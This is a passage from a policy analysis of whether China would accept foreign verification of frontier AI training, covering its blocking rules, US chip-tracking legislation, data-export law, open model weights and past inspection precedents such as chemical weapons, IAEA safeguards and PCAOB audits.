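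The investigation did not concern Xinjiang, and Morrison Foerster found no public report of a final decision against Nuctech. Chinese officials intervened while the Commission was still gathering information. They objected to the breadth of its requests and to its purpose, which they called protectionist. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, official commentary on the April regulation describes such foreign measures as interference in China's internal affairs. Geng had used the same term for sanctions over Xinjiang, and it now also covers a request for bank records in a subsidy case.

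The consequences for a company depend on where it does business. Suppose American officials asked a Dutch chip supplier's Shanghai office for sales records to learn whether its chips had reached the Xinjiang police. If China's Justice Ministry declared the request improper, as it did in the Nuctech case, an office that handed over the records could face administrative penalties, and its staff could face limits on leaving the country. If the office refused, the parent company might breach its obligations in the United States. Even without such a declaration, the supply chain regulation and China's data laws could restrict disclosure, so the office would need legal advice before replying.

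Lawyers differ on whether the Nuctech order binds people outside China. Morrison Foerster describes it as a ban on assistance by anyone in the country. Debevoise thinks the regulation arguably reaches further, but doubts that a request to a company in Europe would count as improper. The Chinese lawyers Zheng and Ying and their colleagues at the firm Han Kun read the regulation as covering organisations and individuals "whether inside or outside China".

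Companies also face lawsuits from Chinese business partners. In early 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company that is not itself under sanctions, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million. Haiyue had sent the money through the banks to pay for oil, and they froze it or passed it to the US Treasury after Washington sanctioned the recipient. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them. A Chinese cloud company might try a similar claim if it lost customers after an auditor reported its training runs to a foreign regulator, though no court has yet ruled on such a claim.

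### Would Beijing say the same about a treaty on training runs?

A reciprocal treaty on frontier AI would meet many of these objections, because China would have consented to it and American laboratories would have the same duties as Chinese ones. The subject would also be less sensitive, since an inspector checking the size of a training run would not be judging how Chinese police treat Uyghurs.

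China's new regulations would not block inspections under a treaty that China had ratified, either. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) summarises the definition of an improper measure as one that breaches international law and basic norms and harms China's interests. Such an inspection would hardly meet that definition. An American regulator who asked DeepSeek directly for its training records would be in a much worse position, and so would DeepSeek if it answered. Morrison Foerster names AI among the sensitive sectors in which Chinese regulators are likely to act.

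The Nuctech case weakens the argument that Beijing objects because the subject is sensitive. Subsidies to a scanner company are far less sensitive than detention camps, and Beijing still blocked the inquiry. In both disputes, foreigners judged a Chinese organisation without China's agreement, and in the Nuctech case they also wanted records from inside the country. Consent and reciprocity therefore probably matter more to Beijing than the topic. Judging by the vote in Geneva, Beijing does not accept UN backing as a substitute for either.

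The two subjects would also be hard to separate in practice, because they involve some of the same companies and buildings. SenseTime and iFlytek, both on the Entity List since 2019, now develop large language models. According to the Treasury, a subsidiary of the computer maker Dawning built a cloud computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that the authorities use to monitor people and predict crimes. A treaty requiring both countries to declare every large cluster of AI chips might cover that centre. Under managed access rules, inspectors could count its chips without seeing the police data, but Beijing would have to trust them to look no further.

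Chinese negotiators would also have reason to ask how inspection findings would be used. American officials need only specific facts and reasonable cause to put a company on the Entity List, and an inspector's notes could supply both. A treaty could forbid governments from using inspection results for sanctions, but a breach would be hard for Beijing to prove because Washington could say it had learned the same facts elsewhere.

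## How does China treat foreign access to its chips, data and models?

Checking frontier AI development in China would require access to some combination of the chips, the records of how developers use them, and the models. Beijing objects to foreign monitoring of the chips and requires official approval before many records reach foreigners. Yet it lets Chinese companies publish whole models for anyone to download.

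### Location checks and the H20 summons

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some chips still get there through other countries. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods.

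On 31 July 2025, long before Congress voted, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden ways in, in the H20, a less advanced chip sold in China. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not claim to have tested an H20.

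Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and allowed no remote access or control. It added in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that chips should not have such features. The regulator had grouped together quite different features, since a chip could report its location without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that a foreign chip has no hidden functions, and American lawmakers were openly proposing to add one of these features.

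Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for the company at only 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a bigger threat. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Officials acted more quietly on the H20. By 12 August 2025 they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging its use, especially for government work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

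### The tracking bill and the chip trade in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. That month, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. If so, the Chinese regulator was right that tracking was feasible, but this does not show that the H20 could already be tracked.

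In July the bill was one of three on chips that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include all three bills, according to Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package. That week Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits.

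American politicians have been open about the purpose of tracking, and one supporter praised the bill in a House Foreign Affairs Committee release for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". China gains nothing from such a check, even if the United States carries it out openly.

The bill could lead to inspections in China. Its March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to any foreign country and allows "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises. A Chinese company that had bought American chips legally might therefore have to admit auditors under American law. Rehman objects that periodic visits are too predictable, because a smuggler could move the chips before the auditors arrived.

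Few American chips were entering mainland China by then anyway. In January 2026 Washington began approving H200 sales case by case. The H200 is more powerful than the H20. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

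Beijing then added its own limits on H200 imports. The first chips arrived in August under individual Chinese import licences, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without explaining why.

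Republic World attributes these limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. The accusation against the H20 served that policy by giving companies another reason to buy Chinese chips. Fear of backdoors does not fully explain the limits, because officials who thought American chips were dangerous would hardly have let the country's largest internet companies have tens of thousands of them. The security concern may still be sincere, but the summons is weaker evidence about verification than it first appears.

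Beijing's complaints in November 2026 were about lost access to chips and had even less to do with checks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, citing a high risk of diversion to China. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted.

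### Who may approve the release of data?

Inspectors can learn little about what a chip is computing from its location. They would need records from the data centre, and Chinese law restricts who may receive them. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval (Cyber Policy Portal translation). Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, lists Article 36 alongside the blocking rules of 2021.

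Article 36 also allows Chinese authorities to approve foreign requests. They are to handle these requests under the treaties China has joined, or under "the principles of equality and reciprocity", according to the text published by China Justice Observer. China could use this provision to grant access under an AI treaty with inspection rights.

The law does not name the authority that gives approval, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out soon after its adoption. An AI treaty would have to name one, or a data-centre manager would not know whom to ask for approval when inspectors arrived.

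Article 36 may not cover every inspector. An American export-control officer enforces the law, but a scientist from an international testing body probably does not. Other Chinese rules would still apply to the scientist:

- The Personal Information Protection Law repeats the Article 36 rule for personal data and sets conditions for sending such data abroad to anyone.
- "Important data", whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it leaves China. Letting someone abroad view the data remotely counts as sending it.
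- The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, forbids sending secrets abroad without approval. It does let state bodies share them in foreign cooperation, under official rules and a confidentiality agreement.

The table gives a simplified reading of how these rules would apply to an AI inspection.

| What an inspector might ask for | Main legal obstacle | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights and technical reports | None, since they are already public | Nobody |
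| The number and type of chips in a commercial data centre | Article 36, if the inspector works for a foreign enforcement agency | The unnamed "competent authority" |
| Logs of training runs | Article 36, and the export rules if officials class the logs as important data | The same authority, or the Cyberspace Administration |
| Training data and users' conversations | Personal-data rules | Usually the Cyberspace Administration; the competent authority for foreign enforcement agencies |
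| Computing work for the army or police | Secrecy rules | The secrecy authorities, who would probably refuse |

Inspectors checking the size of a training run might need only the chip count and the logs. Under managed access, they could read the logs on a computer inside the building, with customers' names hidden, and take away only an agreed total. Even this would need approval in advance, because showing a document to a foreign official may count as providing data.

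The penalties would make employees cautious. Under the Data Security Law, a company that endangers national sovereignty or security by the way it handles "core data", the most sensitive category, faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, and serious cases can lead to criminal charges, according to Gibson Dunn. Tracing how chips reached a data centre could also breach the supply chain regulation of April 2026. RegFollower, a regulatory news service, reports that enforcement agencies have broad discretion over what counts as a violation.

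The main weakness of these routes for a verifier is that approval is at officials' discretion. They could sign a treaty and then delay each inspection for weeks over paperwork while a training run finished. To prevent this, the treaty would need to approve access to a defined list of records in advance, or treat requests as approved if officials didn't respond by a deadline.

### Hidden monitoring in Claude Code

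Chinese officials alleged another backdoor in July 2026, this time in software. On 8 July, the operators of a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry issued a warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They said some versions could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic's servers without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The versions dated from April to June, according to Raffaele Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

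This accusation had a firmer basis than the one against the H20. The week before, a Reddit post had described hidden code in the tool. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, then confirmed that the company had started an experiment in March to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. He said the next release would remove the code.

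Shihipar did not confirm the Chinese account of what the tool collected. Code that detects account misuse is not a backdoor in the usual sense of a hidden way to get into or control a system. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, reports that Anthropic also said it had never authorised people in China to use the tool.

The database's operators told users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code. The upgraded version would still send users' prompts to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, so the operators' stated objection was to data collection that users had not agreed to. However, China has also not approved Anthropic's services for public use. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of distillation, banned its employees from using Claude Code entirely.

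### What do open weights reveal?

Chinese developers that publish their models' weights give foreigners more to examine than tracking software could collect. A tester abroad can run such a model freely and retrain it not to refuse requests, which may reveal dangerous abilities that the refusals had hidden. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models whose weights were already public.

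The weights reveal much less about how the developer trained the model. Researchers often estimate the computing power used in training with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published files, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek. Training on twice as much text would have doubled the true number of operations without changing the size of the files.

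The weight files also do not show which chips the developer used, how many training runs failed first, or whether it has a stronger unreleased model. Open weights alone would not be enough to verify a limit on training runs, but testers could use them to challenge a developer's claims about what a finished model can do.

Foreign testing of an unreleased model would require more trust, because a laboratory would have to hand over the weights or let outsiders query the model through a controlled connection. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a more limited form of cooperation from 2025. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks using Inspect, software written by Britain's AI Security Institute. Because only the software came from Britain, the example shows that Chinese and British testers can share methods, but not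 that a Chinese company would give British testers an unreleased model.

Chinese law leaves some room for such tests. The British institute is not a law enforcement body, so Article 36 probably would not apply. But the Data Security Law also lets the government control exports of data connected with controlled items, and Beijing's draft AI export controls could require a licence for some weights. Foreign testers also lack an obvious partner in China. The country's AI safety association, launched in February 2025, had no dedicated staff or budget when AI Frontiers described it later that year.

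### Checks that a rival controls

Beijing's record with chips and software suggests that it objects mainly to technical checks controlled by a rival. In the H20 case, China's own regulator asked a foreign company for technical evidence that a product was safe, much as an international inspector might ask DeepSeek. Article 36 allows disclosure on equal terms, and in the warning about Claude Code, Beijing accepted a version without the hidden code.

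Beijing opposed the chip-tracking bill even though Congress debated it in public, so secrecy is only part of the objection. Under the bill and in the Claude Code experiment, Americans would hold the results and use them to keep technology away from China, which would learn nothing in return. A treaty in which both countries tracked their chips and shared the results would be different, but no one offered this in these disputes, so they are not evidence that Beijing would accept it.

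Chinese officials could also object to a reciprocal scheme that relied on American hardware, on the grounds that the hardware might contain backdoors. They would probably want to take the devices apart before using them, or use devices that engineers from both countries had built together. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese hardware.

American chip tracking will become less useful as Chinese chips spread. Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to *The Inversion*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, and in April 2026 DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei chips. Congress can order Nvidia to track its products but has no such power over Huawei, so anyone who wants to count China's AI chips will increasingly need Beijing's cooperation.

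## When has China accepted foreign inspectors, and on what terms?

China has let foreign inspectors in before. Teams from an international agency have visited its chemical plants since the late 1990s, American officials have checked on computers imported into China since 1998, and American audit inspectors have read its accounting firms' files since 2022. It has also kept inspectors out, as in July 2021, when it refused a second World Health Organization (WHO) study of the origins of Covid-19. These cases are better evidence of the terms Beijing will accept than official texts are, but they are few and none concerns AI.

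### Chemical plants

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before it took effect. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a selection of them. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and has received hundreds of these inspections. China also declared former weapons production sites.

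The convention also provides for a stronger measure, the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. The host can then use managed access, for example by letting inspectors enter only a few rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would react to one.

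China had good reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia took on the same duties, and Japan had to destroy the chemical weapons its army had left in China during the Second World War, with inspectors watching. Chinese companies would have lost trade if China had stayed out, because the convention bars members from selling some chemicals to non-members. A Chinese government office receives and escorts the inspectors, but this was not a special concession to China, since every member must have such an office.

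### A list of nuclear sites

In September 1985 China offered to open some of its civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, the offer surprised delegates at the agency's annual conference because China was the only acknowledged nuclear power with no civilian site under international safeguards. No treaty required China to make the offer, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. But it had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that July and wanted to buy foreign reactors, so it had a commercial reason to reassure suppliers.

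The terms are in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), the French text of the safeguards agreement:

- China gives the agency a list of peaceful facilities and may add or remove any of them.
- The agency chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect.
- China must consent to each inspector, but if repeated refusals hold up inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board.
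- Inspectors may have to read the most sensitive design documents in China, without taking copies away.
- China keeps the accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements.
- Either side may end the agreement on six months' notice.

China may withdraw material from a listed facility if it notifies the agency. Inspectors can therefore tell whether material has left without notice, but they have no right to look for a weapons programme at an unlisted plant. The preamble states that the agreement has a different purpose from safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons.

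Few of China's nuclear facilities are open to international inspectors. In a 2002 statement published by the Acronym Institute, China said that nine were under safeguards. By 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency listed one power reactor and one enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly review of nuclear policy (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but the 2024 list included only one of China's more than 50 power reactors. The agency found no sign that China had withdrawn safeguarded material without declaring it.

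China went further on paper when it signed an Additional Protocol in December 1998. In most countries, such a protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. China's took effect on 28 March 2002, and Chinese diplomats pointed out that no other nuclear-weapon state had yet brought one into force. But China's version left out most of that access. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) shows that it omits Articles 4 to 9 of the standard text, which cover extra visits and environmental sampling over wide areas. China agreed mainly to report on its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

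The American protocol keeps those articles, but the United States may exclude any activity of direct national security significance without giving a reason. Uribe and colleagues note that in theory it could use this exclusion to block the extra visits entirely. China deleted the right of access and the United States can override it, so both governments kept control of what inspectors could see.

China has also accepted outside review that is only advisory. In July 2025, a 24-member team organised by the IAEA spent 12 days examining how China regulates nuclear safety. The team praised the regulator's progress and encouraged it to improve its inspections and emergency planning. Such missions come at the government's invitation and do not check whether it is meeting its commitments to other states.

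### American visits to Chinese computers

The closest precedent for checks on AI chips began after President Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998. With the Chinese government's permission, American officials started making end-use visits, in which they go to a Chinese buyer's premises to confirm that it is using a licensed American product for the civilian purpose stated in the licence. By 2000 they had made 100 visits, most of them to check high-performance computers, according to the Commerce Department.

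China did not reliably give that permission. In 2002 the Commerce Department published the names of 11 foreign companies it had been unable to check, nine of them in China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Verified End Users*. The Chinese had frustrated American teams for years before an agreement in April 2004, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). Kenneth Juster, the official in charge of export controls, said that visits became more routine only after that agreement.

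In the 2004 agreement, Juster and a vice minister at China's Commerce Ministry exchanged letters setting procedures for the visits. China stood to gain more access to controlled technology in return. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, explained that the United States wanted to sell more of it to China but needed confidence in how buyers used it. At the same talks, the two governments set up a working group to consider China's complaint about its treatment under American anti-dumping law, according to USINFO (2004). In 2005 the United States licensed about $2.4 billion of exports to China and refused $12.5 million.

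The Chinese ministry came to control access. It arranges the visits, and for some American licences the Chinese importer must first obtain a statement from it about who will use the goods, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Beijing can therefore delay without openly refusing, and it did so again around 2020.

Under a US policy set in October 2022, the Commerce Department could put a buyer on a warning list if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, and could move the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks soon resumed, and the department took about 25 Chinese organisations off the warning list that December and 27 more the following August. China's Commerce Ministry welcomed the August removals as good for normal trade.

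These visits show that Beijing has accepted some checks run by a rival. The United States chooses which buyer to inspect and uses the findings in its own licensing decisions, and China sends no inspectors to America in return. But each visit requires Chinese consent, which a tracking device inside a chip would not.

### The audit papers

The dispute over audit papers began with American law. Auditors keep working papers that show what they examined in a company's accounts and why they approved the figures. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors, including foreign ones, of companies whose shares trade in the United States. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for more than a decade it could not fully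 inspect those in mainland China and Hong Kong.

China refused on grounds of secrecy and jurisdiction. Rules from 2009 required Chinese regulators to lead any on-site inspection of this kind, or foreign regulators to rely on their results. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. Audit papers can contain information about state-owned companies, their customers and their contracts, and Chinese officials said some of it might be secret. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding audit papers, and the firms answered that Chinese law prevented them from handing the papers over.

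In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The scandal changed the politics in Washington, and that December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities had obstructed its inspections, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The board made its first such finding in 2021. According to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk, with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

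Chinese companies' share prices fell sharply in March 2022, after the SEC began naming those that might face a ban. Within days Liu He, a Chinese vice premier, said that talks with the Americans were making progress and that the government supported foreign listings. In April China's securities regulator proposed dropping the 2009 requirement that Chinese officials lead inspections. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including the oil company PetroChina and the insurer China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, the two countries' regulators signed an agreement.

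They described it quite differently. The Chinese column in the table is based on the statement the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued on the day of the signing.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The board alone decides, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Inspectors obtain the papers through Chinese regulators |
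| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to staff | Interviews take place with Chinese participation and help |
| Basis | American law requires complete access | Both countries may inspect firms in the other's jurisdiction |

Both accounts can be accurate, because a Chinese official may deliver papers that an American chose and may sit in the room while an American asks the questions. With this wording, the PCAOB could tell Congress that nobody had restricted its work, and Beijing could tell its public that foreign officials had worked through Chinese institutions on equal terms. The reciprocity was mostly formal, since few American companies list their shares in mainland China. The SEC also said inspectors could accept a limited form of managed access, in which they would view some information, such as personal data, without taking it away.

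American officials were wary of the agreement. Erica Williams, the board's chair, said it granted complete access "on paper", as quoted in *China-Based Companies* (2022), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) warned that compliance would decide whether hundreds of companies had to leave American markets.

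The inspections took place in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory with its own legal system. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked there for nine weeks from September 2022. They reviewed four audits by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious faults in seven of the eight. In most of these cases the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. On 15 December the board cancelled its finding of obstruction and announced that it had obtained complete access. Congress kept up the pressure by cutting the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

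In November 2023 the board fined three firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and some of their staff, a total of about $7.9 million. Most of that amount was for PwC employees sharing answers to internal training tests. An American regulator had gone beyond inspection to enforcement against firms on Chinese territory. Enforcement is the most demanding of the six steps of oversight, and Beijing had refused the earlier steps for more than ten years.

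The board had the access it wanted to the auditors of listed companies. The main reservation is that some of the companies whose papers mattered most to the Chinese state were delisting from New York. The Chinese government accepted inspection but also reduced what could be inspected, as it can by shortening its list of nuclear sites.

### The test ban, signed but not ratified

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but has never ratified it. The negotiations show what Chinese diplomats ask for when they can shape a treaty. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a study by the Chinese arms-control scholar Zou Yunhua, says that China held firm on two demands in the later stages: protection against abuse of on-site inspections, and a requirement that every state able to test nuclear weapons join before the treaty took effect.

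In negotiations over the nuclear test ban treaty, China wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's executive council, or 34 of its 51 members. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The United States wanted a lower threshold for the test ban treaty, and the two governments settled on 30 votes.

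China also objected to evidence from national technical means, such as satellites, because few countries have good ones and the rest cannot easily check the evidence. The treaty allows countries to request an inspection based on this evidence as well as on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, was disappointed that the text gave the two equal status, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank.

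An incident three years earlier helps explain this view. In 1993 American officials said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to have Saudi and Chinese personnel search the containers in a Saudi port, with American experts advising. They found none of the chemicals. The US government did not apologise, and the *Yinhe* became a standard Chinese example of inspections based on a rival's faulty intelligence.

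Since signing, China has kept some of the treaty's obligations without ratifying it. Sha said his government would not conduct tests before ratification and spoke of its "political commitment" to the treaty, The Independent reported. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the treaty's monitoring network includes 12 facilities in China, among them stations that detect seismic waves from underground explosions. Certification has been slow. A ceremony for the installation of the Kunming station, which detects very low-frequency sound, took place in 2013, according to the CTBTO, but the station received its certificate only in October 2025, Global Times (2025) reported.

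The stations send data, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. This mattered in February 2026, when the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of having tested in secret. He said it had muffled explosions by "decoupling", or setting them off in a large underground cavity. China denied it. Without concealment, monitors can detect and identify explosions of a kiloton or more with high confidence in all environments, according to a scientific study cited in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, but decoupling can hide smaller ones. An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty was not in force, and China had made inspections harder to start even once it is.

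### What China refused outright

China supports, in principle, verification of the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that visits would put trade secrets at risk without catching violators. Chinese diplomats have asked for new talks on binding verification ever since and blame the United States for the deadlock. This position is easy to hold while the United States blocks the talks, and it has not required any Chinese laboratory to admit inspectors.

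In 2019 and 2020 Washington proposed nuclear arms control talks with China and Russia, but China declined to join. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department and later China's UN ambassador, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. At the time the United States had about 5,800 warheads and China about 320. In a nuclear policy paper of April 2026, the ministry still argued that China had "always exercised the utmost restraint" over the size of its arsenal and had never competed with others on numbers.

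Li Bin, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a further reason. He argues that a small nuclear force survives by keeping an enemy unsure how many weapons there are and where they are. If inspectors counted Chinese and American missiles under the same rules, China would lose more protection than the United States. The argument has weakened somewhat as China's arsenal has grown, but it could also apply to AI if China believed that an accurate count of its chips would show how far behind it was.

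China accepted one WHO study and refused the next. In January 2021 it received an international team in Wuhan, which worked with an equal number of Chinese experts. Their joint report called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but some foreign members complained that they had not received raw data on early patients. In July the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in the area. Six days later Zeng Yixin, a vice minister of health, rejected the plan as contrary to common sense and science. The request concerned only China and came while American intelligence agencies were investigating the same theory, and China faced no penalty for refusing.

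### Testing the pattern

Five conditions might explain when China accepts foreign inspectors: all parties have equal duties, inspectors get only managed access, a Chinese agency acts as intermediary, refusal would have serious consequences, and the inspections don't rely on intelligence from China's rivals. The table compares the main cases. Its estimates of the consequences of refusal are rough.

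| Case | Equal duties | Managed access | Chinese agency in between | Cost of refusal | Rivals' intelligence excluded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | No | Accepted |
| Nuclear safeguards | No, China has fewer | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Mostly | Accepted |
| End-use visits | No, only China hosts them | Little known | Yes | High | No | Accepted, with delays |
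| Audit papers | Formally | Limited | Yes | Very high | Yes | Accepted after a decade |
| Test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low since signing | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Trilateral nuclear talks | In principle | Never reached | Never reached | Low | No | Refused |
| Second WHO study | No | Unsettled | Likely | Low | Doubtful | Refused |

China's decisions best fit the explanation that it accepts inspection when refusing would hurt it. It gave access to the audit papers when a trading ban threatened about 200 companies, and end-use visits resumed when buyers risked losing access to American goods. It refused the WHO, which had nothing to threaten it with. Pressure also played a part in the test-ban talks. A Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had "exerted great pressure upon China".

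But heavy penalties do not always work, as American sanctions over Xinjiang show. One difference is that the audit law specified exactly how Beijing could end the threat and left the decision to an inspection board with a narrow technical task. Companies on the Entity List over Xinjiang had no comparable way off it. The audits also concerned companies that wanted foreign investors, while the sanctions concerned the state's treatment of its own citizens.

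Whether duties are equal explains less about China's decisions on inspection than Chinese officials suggest. China has accepted end-use visits, which go only one way, and an audit agreement that is mostly one-way. It has not ratified the test ban, which has equal duties, although Beijing could reply that the duties are not equal while the United States has not ratified it either. The nuclear safeguards are unequal in China's favour, and Beijing has been comfortable with them for more than 35 years. China seems to insist on equality when refusing would do it little harm, and otherwise to accept wording that presents the arrangement as equal.

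The end-use visits also break the rule against using rivals' intelligence, because American officials may choose whom to visit based on what their own agencies have learned. China signed the test-ban treaty even after losing the argument over such intelligence. Beijing strongly prefers to keep rivals' intelligence out of inspections, but it has given way when it wanted the rest of an agreement.

Every case in which China accepted inspectors involved a Chinese intermediary, but so does the test ban, and many treaties require something similar of all members, so an intermediary is better understood as a minimum condition for acceptance. Without one, American auditors would have collected papers directly from a firm in Shanghai, which Chinese law forbade.

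When China accepted inspectors, it could usually limit what they inspected. It chooses which nuclear sites are open to inspection. Its companies can avoid end-use visits by not buying licensed American goods, and its state-owned companies avoided audit inspections by delisting from New York's stock exchanges. The challenge inspection is the clear exception because it could in theory reach any building in China, but no one has used it.

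Some of these conditions are hard to separate because there are so few cases. The audit agreement combined a severe threat, a narrow subject and a face-saving procedure, so it is impossible to tell which of these were necessary for Beijing to agree.

### Why AI is a harder case

A similar American threat would be less effective for AI. The threatened trading ban frightened Beijing because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Those companies also want American chips, but few were reaching mainland China by late 2026, so Washington would gain little by threatening to withhold them. Offering to resume sales in exchange for inspections might work better if China still wanted the chips.

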